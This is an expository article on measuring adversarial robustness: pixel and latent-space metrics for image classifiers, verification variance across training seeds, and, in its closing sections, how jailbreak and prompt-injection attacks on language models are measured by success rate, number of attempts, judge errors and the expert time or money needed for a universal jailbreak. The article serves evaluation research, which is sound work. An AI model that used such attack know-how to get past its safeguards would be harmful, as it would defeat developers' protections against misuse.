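The network nn has a mean distance of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022, which gives s = 0.66. For net_256x2 the figures are 0.037 and 0.015, so s = 0.39. According to the formulas, both have a frequency of about 91% at a threshold of 0.057, which is 14.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. On the same scale, their severities at this threshold are about 6.3 for nn and 8.6 for net_256x2. Frequency would not distinguish the two networks at this threshold but would at a lower one, as with the network-in-network.

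Networks also differ in which images are fragile. Bosman and colleagues ranked the test images by distance for each network. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that, for MNIST classifiers, the distribution of distances usually differs significantly from one digit to another.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in distance between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. But the mean distance was smaller on the test images for ten networks and the same for the other two. The study used the same 100 test images for every network, and those images may have been harder, so this is only weak evidence that training images are slightly more robust.

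Larger networks and adversarial training leave wider gaps between proofs and attacks. One convolutional MNIST network, convMedG, came in three versions. Adding the average gap to the mean proved distance gives an upper limit on the true mean distance:

| Training of convMedG | Mean proved distance | Average gap | Range for the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.127 | 0.016 | 0.127 to 0.143 |
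| Adversarial, changes up to 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.053 | 0.133 to 0.186 |
| Adversarial, changes up to 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.036 | 0.288 to 0.324 |

The third version is the most robust on these images. The ranges for the first two overlap, so the proofs do not establish whether the milder adversarial training helped.

### The same training with a different random seed

A proof applies to only one trained network. Researchers comparing training methods want to know how robust each method's networks usually are, and robustness can vary with the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training.

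Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten four-layer networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They then tried to prove each network robust on the same 100 test images, allowing five minutes per proof. They did the same with ten networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, stopping training at 84% accuracy. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines quickly computed bounds on each ReLU with the splitting described above. It won the annual neural network verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

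| Data | Threshold | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on the frost pictures. Le and Cao compared the variation in robustness with the largest gains that 11 papers had reported for new training methods, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gave a confidence interval.

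The MNIST variation is far too large to come from the choice of images, but it partly reflects the choice of threshold. About 60% of the proved distances, over all seeds and images, lie between 0.006 and 0.008, so a small shift in the distances moves a large share of images across the threshold of 0.007. Typical distances probably differ between seeds by only about 0.001, a seventh of the threshold. Frequency is much more stable at thresholds that have few distances near them.

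On the frost pictures, most of the variation between seeds could be chance. Even if every seed had the same underlying share of robust pictures, testing on 100 pictures would produce a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points at a threshold of 0.0005, close to the observed 4.9. Le and Cao split the pictures into two halves and checked whether the seeds that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was 0.42 at this threshold and ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 across thresholds, compared with at least 0.97 on MNIST. But the standard deviation of 11.8 points at a threshold of 0.0009 is too large to come from the chance choice of pictures.

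Two further points weaken the comparison with the 11 papers. The ten networks were trained in the ordinary way, while the papers tested methods designed to make networks robust, whose results may vary less between seeds. A proof that runs out of time also counts as a failure, so some seeds may have produced networks that were harder to analyse but no less robust. One cannot tell how many without upper limits from an attack.

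Still, nobody should rank two training methods by a small difference between single networks. If the standard deviation between seeds is s, the difference between one network from each method has a standard deviation of s × √2. With n seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is s × √(2 ÷ n). For a true difference d to equal two standard errors,

n = 8 × s² ÷ d²

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report a gain in proved accuracy of up to 5.4 points over a related training method. If results varied by 5 points between seeds, it would take about 7 seeds per method to establish a gain of this size. It would take about 38 if they varied by 11.8 points, and about 230 if they varied by 28.9.

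The same formula applies to severity, with s and d measured as distances. Le and Cao do not report distances, so their results don't show how much severity varies between seeds. It could also vary because severity is averaged over only the vulnerable images, and that set is very different when 10% of images are vulnerable than when 90% are. The LeNet differences in severity of 0.7 and 1.3 each compare two single networks, so they could come from the seed alone.

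Someone who deploys one particular network can ignore the other seeds, since the proofs hold for the network in use. But if that network was chosen as the best of ten seeds on a test set, its score on that set is too favourable, and it needs a new test on images that played no part in the choice.

### How large a network can be

The solver has no fixed limit on network size. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But on average only 1,906 of those ReLUs were undecided, and the network misclassified 73% of unaltered images. The same solver failed to settle 16% of the images for the 500-ReLU network with semidefinite training.

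More recent verifiers are faster, but training on adversarial examples still makes networks difficult to verify. Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on a small residual network for CIFAR-10, with an hour per attempt. Every attempt failed for 19% of the test images, and this rose to 60% with adversarial training.

Larger thresholds are also harder to verify, even for other kinds of change. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. With a limit of 30 minutes for most cases, it settled 99.8% of cases when up to three pixels could change and 86.6% when up to five could.

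Bosman and colleagues conclude that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of adjustable numbers. For the leading models on RobustBench, adversarial frequency therefore remains an estimate that a better attack could raise.

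## Images changed through a generative model

The solvers and attacks described so far measure a change by how much it alters the pixel values, so they leave out many changes a person would call small. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns some of the background into ink and some of the ink into background, so the L-infinity distance can reach 255 even though the digit reads the same. Adversarial frequency with a threshold of 20 does not count such a change. In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis adapt frequency and severity to changes of this kind by using a distance that is not based on pixel values.

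### Changing an image by its code

A generative model is a network that produces new images resembling those in its training set. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. Buzhinsky and colleagues use codes of 64 numbers for MNIST digits and 511 numbers for colour photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, which contain 49,152 pixel values. Such a short code cannot store every pixel separately, so altering it tends to change thousands of pixels together and affect properties of the whole picture, such as the tilt of a head or the lighting.

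To change a real photograph, one finds a code from which the model approximately reconstructs it, then changes the code and generates a new image. Buzhinsky and colleagues train a separate model for each class, so changing a code in the church model should still produce a church. If a classifier labels the new image a bedroom, that counts as a failure.

They don't start the search at the photograph's own code, l, but shrink it first:

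starting code = l ÷ √(1 + σ²)

Here σ is a chosen noise level. The numbers in a typical code follow a standard bell curve, with a variance of 1. Adding random noise of variance σ² would raise the variance to 1 + σ² and produce codes that were rare in training. Dividing by √(1 + σ²) shrinks the numbers so that their variance is 1 again.

The search then adds a change Δ to the starting code. Its size is the root-mean-square change per number:

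latent distance = ‖Δ‖₂ ÷ √n

where ‖Δ‖₂ is the L2 length of the change and n is how many numbers the code has. Under the noise model, shorter changes are always more likely, so a limit on this distance is also a limit on how improbable the change may be.

The resulting measures resemble those of 2016 but differ in almost every part:

| | 2016 measures | Latent measures |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Largest change to any pixel value | Root-mean-square change to the code |
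| Starting point | The original image | The shrunken code |
| Failure | The answer differs from the original answer | The answer differs from the correct class |
| Frequency | Share of images with a failure within the threshold | Reported as its complement, the share without one |
| Severity | Mean distance over the vulnerable images | Mean distance over all images |

An image that the classifier already gets wrong at the starting code has a latent distance of zero. It counts as a failure and makes severity worse, whereas under the 2016 definitions a stable mistake affects neither measure. Latent severity needs no threshold, but it does depend on σ. (The paper writes ε for the noise level and ρ for the latent threshold, so neither letter has its 2016 meaning.)

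Shrinking also moves the code, but the reported distance does not count this movement. The photographs' codes all have a root-mean-square size of 1, so shrinking shifts them by 0.11 when σ is 0.5 and by 0.29 when σ is 1. On photographs of faces, the search then needs to add less than 0.1 on average, so most of the movement goes uncounted. Buzhinsky and colleagues observe that the images generated from shrunken codes still look close to the originals, so the omission is less serious than one would think from the numbers.

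### Fifteen classifiers for each dataset

Buzhinsky and colleagues tested classifiers on MNIST, on CelebA (photographs of faces, which the classifier labels female or male) and on LSUN (photographs of scenes, here bedrooms and church exteriors). For each dataset they trained 15 small networks, three for each of five kinds of training:

- brief training, which stops early so that accuracy stays low;
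- plain training on unaltered images;
- augmented training, on images with small distortions, colour changes and erased patches;
- noise training, on images with strong visible noise, which they used instead of adversarial training to save computing time;
- combined training, with both augmentation and noise.

Their attack is projected gradient descent, applied to the code instead of the pixels. They measured frequency by running it at a fixed threshold, with restarts. They measured severity by starting with a very large limit and small steps, then recording the size of the change that first fooled the classifier. On the photographs, a single run of this severity search gave nearly the same averages as several runs.

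The table gives their results for reconstructed photographs at σ = 0.5, converted from the share of images that survive to the share that fail. Pixel severity is the mean L2 distance over all images, expressed as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. Larger severities are better.

| Data and training | Accuracy | Pixel severity | Latent severity | Latent frequency at 0.1 |
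|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, brief | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.070 | 78.0% |
| Faces, plain | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.095 | 66.2% |
| Faces, augmented | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.090 | 69.6% |
| Faces, noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.088 | 73.4% |
| Faces, combined | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.082 | 75.8% |
| Scenes, brief | 93.9% | 0.0017 | 0.065 | 68.3% |
| Scenes, plain | 98.4% | 0.0023 | 0.098 | 55.6% |
| Scenes, augmented | 97.4% | 0.0036 | 0.099 | 58.5% |
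| Scenes, noise | 92.8% | 0.0140 | 0.103 | 62.4% |
| Scenes, combined | 93.6% | 0.0149 | 0.094 | 67.8% |

Measured by pixel severity, the face classifiers trained with noise are four times as robust as those trained without it, and the scene classifiers are six times as robust. Neither gain carries over to latent changes. On faces, both latent measures get worse. On scenes, latent severity improves slightly, from 0.098 to 0.103, but latent frequency worsens from 55.6% to 62.4%. On MNIST, pixel severity more than doubles, while latent severity barely changes (0.339 to 0.336) and latent frequency at a threshold of 0.3 rises from 52.7% to 56.6%.

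The rises of about 7 points in latent frequency on the photographs are about 2.5 standard errors with 600 images, and part of them comes from ordinary errors. When the latent code is unchanged, the plain scene classifiers get 96.6% of the reconstructions right and the noise-trained ones 89.9%. This 6.7-point difference accounts for nearly all of the gap in latent frequency on scenes, much as ordinary errors explained the comparison between adversarial training and MMR-Universal on CIFAR-10. On faces, ordinary errors account for only about 2 of the 7 points.

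The difference is clearer on scenes that the model generates from random codes. Latent severity is almost the same for plain training (0.056) and noise training (0.058), but latent frequency is 75.6% for plain training and 92.7% for noise training. Ordinary mistakes explain fewer than 3 points of that 17-point gap. Frequency therefore separates two groups of classifiers that severity does not, the reverse of how Bastani and colleagues meant severity to be used. This can happen because severity averages over all images. With plain training, 24.4% of the images lie beyond 0.1 and so contribute at least 0.024 to the mean of 0.056. These very robust images raise the average enough to obscure how fragile the others are.

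Buzhinsky and colleagues call the relation between pixel and latent robustness inconclusive, because pixel severity has a slight positive correlation with latent severity but a negative correlation with the share of images that survive a latent attack. They suggest that the two latent results may differ because the measures use different searches. The paper gives no adversarial frequency for pixel changes, so it is unclear whether noise training would also have done well on that measure.

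In these experiments, more accurate classifiers tended to be more robust to latent changes. Classifiers trained with noise also showed slight pixel robustness. They failed at about the same latent distance as those trained without it, but the images that fooled them were farther from the originals in pixels.

A smaller test on ImageNet compared four ordinary classifiers with one trained for robustness. The robust classifier had 14 times the pixel severity of the best ordinary one. It also had the best latent severity, 0.077 against 0.074 for the next best, but only the third-best latent frequency. With only five classifiers, the test shows little more than that the method runs on larger networks.

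### Why the numbers depend on the distance

A latent frequency of 66.2% for faces and a pixel frequency of 61.5% for the CIFAR-10 network-in-network are both shares of images, but comparing them would be meaningless even on the same dataset, because they measure failures within different sets of changes. A code of 511 numbers can represent only a small fraction of all possible images, so most faint pixel noise produces an image that has no code. Conversely, a shifted digit may have a code close to the original's even though its pixels are far from the original's. Neither frequency therefore bounds the other, and no conversion factor turns a latent severity into a pixel severity.

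Latent distances measured in different generative models aren't directly comparable. For example, two hypothetical models might each have a code made up of a single number that controls the tilt of a face. In the first, trained on passport photographs, changing the number by 1 tilts the face by 10 degrees. In the second, trained on holiday snapshots, the same change tilts it by 20 degrees. If a classifier fails once an upright face tilts by 15 degrees, the latent distance is 1.5 in the first model and 0.75 in the second. At a threshold of 1, the same classifier would count as robust on this face under the first model and vulnerable under the second.

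Latent distance also depends on n, the length of the code, because the size of the change is divided by √n. A change that moves one number by 1.5 and leaves the rest alone has a latent distance of 1.5 ÷ √64 = 0.19 in a code of 64 numbers and 1.5 ÷ √511 = 0.07 in a code of 511. Plain MNIST classifiers appear 3.6 times as robust as plain face classifiers, with latent severities of 0.339 and 0.095, but without the division by √n the average changes are 2.7 and 2.1, a ratio of only 1.3. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives upper limits on the robustness of any classifier when a smooth generative model produces the data. It uses the analysis to study the effects of the model's smoothness and the dimension of its latent space, which is the length of the code.

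Latent distance is no better than pixel distance at measuring how much effort a change takes. Buzhinsky and colleagues point out that tilting one's head is easier than changing one's facial features, and they leave accounting for such differences to later work.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, show that the way images are changed can affect a comparison between standard classifiers and concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features, such as those of a bird, and then use them to predict the label. A generator altered the images either by adding random noise to the code it makes images from or by switching randomly chosen features on or off. On bird photographs, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the standard one at every strength tested, but only the difference with five switched features remained significant after correction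 for multiple tests. On a dataset with ten broad classes, both models almost never changed their answers.

Zhang and colleagues also use randomized smoothing to calculate a certified radius for each classifier. For switched features, different models had the largest radius in different tasks on the same dataset. The failure rate comes from random changes, and the certified radius is only a lower limit on the distance at which a classifier fails, so these two measures are not adversarial frequency and severity.

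### The generator's own faults

The main objection to latent measures is that a classifier may fail because the generator produced a bad image. Buzhinsky and colleagues list this among the threats to their results, and their experiments include examples. Many of the generated church exteriors have visible flaws. On faces with σ at 0.5, about half of the smallest successful changes produced visible artefacts, even though the new codes were more likely than the old ones under the noise model. The images were better with σ at 1. On MNIST, the search had to go so far that it reached codes on which the generator had not been trained.

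Generated images also needed smaller changes than reconstructed ones. For the plain face classifiers, latent severity was 0.067 on generated images and 0.095 on reconstructed ones. Buzhinsky and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the generated images, which makes classifiers less confident even before the images are changed. The ImageNet results are consistent with this explanation, since latent robustness correlated more strongly with accuracy on generated images (0.79 to 0.97) than on real photographs (0.47 to 0.68).

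No one checked the altered images by eye to see whether their class was still clear. A change that makes a female face look male should change the classifier's answer, but the measures would count it as a failure. Buzhinsky and colleagues reply that their definitions require only a change in the classifier's decision. They concede that good scores therefore have not been shown to mean good performance by human judgment, and they suggest asking people to label the altered images.

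They answer the wider objection by noting that they used several datasets and several kinds of generator, and that accuracy correlated with latent robustness in every case. This reasonably supports the correlation, but gives little support to the individual frequencies and severities, which could all be off by different amounts. They also used only one kind of generator per dataset, so the generator's effect cannot be separated from that of the data. Testing the same classifiers on the same photographs with two different generators would show how much of each score is due to the classifier.

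## Language models: success rate and effort

Adversarial frequency and severity both need a distance between inputs. For images, researchers can measure distance in pixels or in latent codes, but there is no agreed distance between two requests to a language model. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording can leave it unchanged. Attackers usually also have a different aim. In a jailbreak, they want an answer that the model's developer trained it to refuse, and they can phrase the request in any way that works.

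The nearest counterpart of frequency is the attack success rate, the share of requests on which an attack gets a forbidden answer. The nearest counterpart of severity is the least effort that works, counted in attempts, queries, money or expert hours. This mapping is an interpretation, not an established definition. If e is the least effort that works on a request and B is the attacker's budget, the two counterparts are

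success rate = Pr[ e ≤ B ]

average effort = E[ e | e ≤ B ]

These are the 2016 formulas with effort in place of distance. The distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example is fixed, but effort depends partly on chance because a language model's output is usually somewhat random. The same request might succeed on the third attempt one day and on the eightieth the next.

In one respect, effort is a better measure for security than the size of the change. Gilmer and colleagues argued that real attackers have little reason to keep pixel changes small, but attackers do have a reason to save effort, since their budgets vary but are always limited.

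### One hundred attempts at 2%

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

which is the formula for the login attacker with several photos. If p is 2%, a hundred attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%. Both 2% and 87% are correct success rates for the same request, attack and model, so neither means much without the number of attempts.

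Requests also differ in difficulty. The table shows three made-up sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 2% per attempt. The last column is the average number of attempts needed in the cases that succeed within 100 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | Success within 1 | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% | 34.7 |
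| 4% for half, zero for the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% | 23.3 |
| 100% for one in fifty, zero for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1 |

For a given average success rate per attempt, variation between requests lowers the share that succeed within K independent attempts, because a request with success rate p succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, and each increase in p adds less to this probability than the one before. If the average is 2%, at most 87% of requests are expected to succeed within 100 independent attempts.

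In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found this effect in real models. They gave 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). The average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it slightly above zero for others that had almost never succeeded before.

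Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread of these chances to predict the success rate for large numbers of attempts. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

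share left after N attempts ≈ (share left after n attempts) × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many requests have a chance of success close to zero, and the success rate grows more slowly when α is smaller. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The formula gives a success rate of 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4 = 84% within 1,000 attempts. If all requests were equally difficult, it would be 99.99%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

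They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts increases, much as rankings did for image classifiers at different thresholds. Of two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one had the lower success rate with one attempt but the higher rate with 15.

All these calculations assume that attempts on the same request are independent, which real attempts often aren't. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. One who keeps sending near-copies of a message that a filter blocks will do worse, because the filter will probably block the copies too. Developers can also ban a user after a few suspicious requests or fix a weakness once they discover it.

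### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things. In one published comparison, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. But the new attack generated 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if the best one passed, while the established attack generated only one. With 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a success rate of 98%. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is more effective with the same number of attempts.

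Many studies also compare an attack that gets many attempts with plain requests that get only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave each plain request 50 attempts at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once on one version of Llama 2. In an earlier study of 17 attacks, the best scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether a response counts as a success), so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the apparent power of these attacks may come from the number of attempts.

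Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the limits on each. At first, one attack got a single response per request and scored 32%, while the other got up to 25 responses and scored 64%. With up to five responses each, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. The second attack was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which would be the counterpart of the frequency curve.

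Researchers must also decide how to combine the results of repeated attempts. Most count a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeds, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts only requests on which every attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, ten independent attempts give nearly 100% by the first definition and 35% by the second. Counting any success suits an attacker who needs one answer and can recognise a good one. Requiring every attempt to succeed measures how reliable an attack is, and the resulting rate falls as the number of attempts grows.

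### Errors by the judge

An attack on an image classifier is easy to check, because it succeeds if the network's label changes. For a language model, a judge has to decide whether the attack succeeded, and it can mistake a harmless response for a forbidden answer. The success rate can therefore be too high as well as too low, unlike an estimated adversarial frequency, which can only be too low.

Judge errors inflate the measured success rate more when each request is attempted many times. Suppose a model never gives a forbidden answer, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its responses as successful attacks. If the judge's errors are independent, the measured success rate after 100 attempts per request would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

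Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without altering the wording. The success rate was 100% according to a judge that only looked for phrases of refusal, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated about 42%, using informal criteria. With only one response per request, the rate was 0% according to all three automatic judges. Repetition alone therefore seems to have got forbidden answers from a model that had refused every request the first time, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

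Even a judge with the same accuracy on two models can make one look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models truly fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of the first model's forbidden answers and wrongly passes 16% of its harmless responses, while the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%:

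0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

### The same success for forty times the effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a case in which the success rate stayed high while the effort rose. The institute, a government body that tests AI systems, looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of forbidden requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. The requests related to biological misuse. The attacks it found performed similarly on both systems. But finding one took an expert 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the later system, which required a new attack.

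Without a time limit, the success rate would be the same for these two systems and for every other system the institute had tested by then, because it had found a universal jailbreak for each one. The effort needed to break these two differs by a factor of about 40. Their success rates would also differ at a lower threshold, like those of the network-in-network pair on CIFAR-10. With a limit of one hour, the expert would have broken the first system but not the second.

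The change is better read as a result for one pair of systems and one kind of request, although the UK government called it a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, against 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and those from others about five hours. An average over all these cases would hide differences that developers and regulators need to know about.

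Another difference from pixel distances is that expert hours can fall even if the model hasn't changed. The 10 minutes for the first system didn't include the time someone else had spent discovering the weakness. If the expert published the seven-hour attack, others might be able to repeat it in minutes until the developer fixed the weakness. A novice, however, would probably need far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack.

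An attacker also does most of the work for a universal jailbreak only once. If the attacker spends seven hours on one and then uses it for 100 requests, the effort is about four minutes per request, plus the time to send them. Severity for images is averaged over separate searches, one for each image, so reuse does not lower it in this way.

### A price for each model

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. To count, an attack had to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. This approach is similar to a minimum-norm attack on images, because it fixes the success rate and estimates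 the smallest budget that reaches it.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | none found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | none found; more than $14,000 |

The last two prices are lower limits only for this set of tools. An expert with a better idea might succeed for much less, and FAR.AI reports that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models. Testing with a limited toolkit overestimates the price, just as an imperfect search overestimates pixel distances. A developer who defended a model only against these tools could also raise the measured price of attacking it without making it much harder to attack in other ways, as happened when LeNet overfitted to one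 search.

Another approach is to fix the budget and report the success rate, since a single price also doesn't show how many requests would succeed on a smaller budget. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, does this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 15 attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If attacks are independent, 100 of them would compromise Gemini 4 Argon at most 1 − 0.977^(100/15) = 14% of the time, though an attacker who learns from failures could exceed this.

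### The other meaning of "severity"

In work on language models, "severity" often means how much harm an answer could do, which is unrelated to adversarial severity. Suppose one jailbreak takes five minutes and produces an insult, while another takes 40 hours and produces a working cyber attack. Under a version of the 2016 measure that uses effort instead of the size of the change, the first is worse because it is easier, but the second is far more harmful.

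The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, rates harm and effort separately in its draft framework for jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the severity category covers how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do and how many kinds of attack it helps with. Effort falls under a separate category, likelihood, which covers how easy the jailbreak is to find and use. The final rating adds the two categories, but the gain in capability limits how high or low it can be.

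Anthropic has published an early draft of its own "jailbreak severity framework". According to SecurityBrief UK, it scores much the same four properties and adds the scores into an initial severity rating. A jailbreak that is easier to find can therefore get a higher severity rating, even if its answers are no more harmful.

The success rate alone measures neither harm nor effort. A judge that checks whether an answer is specific and convincing can still pass a false one. The UK AI Security Institute says of its own results that a model's compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting compliance, potential harm and the resources used as separate figures.
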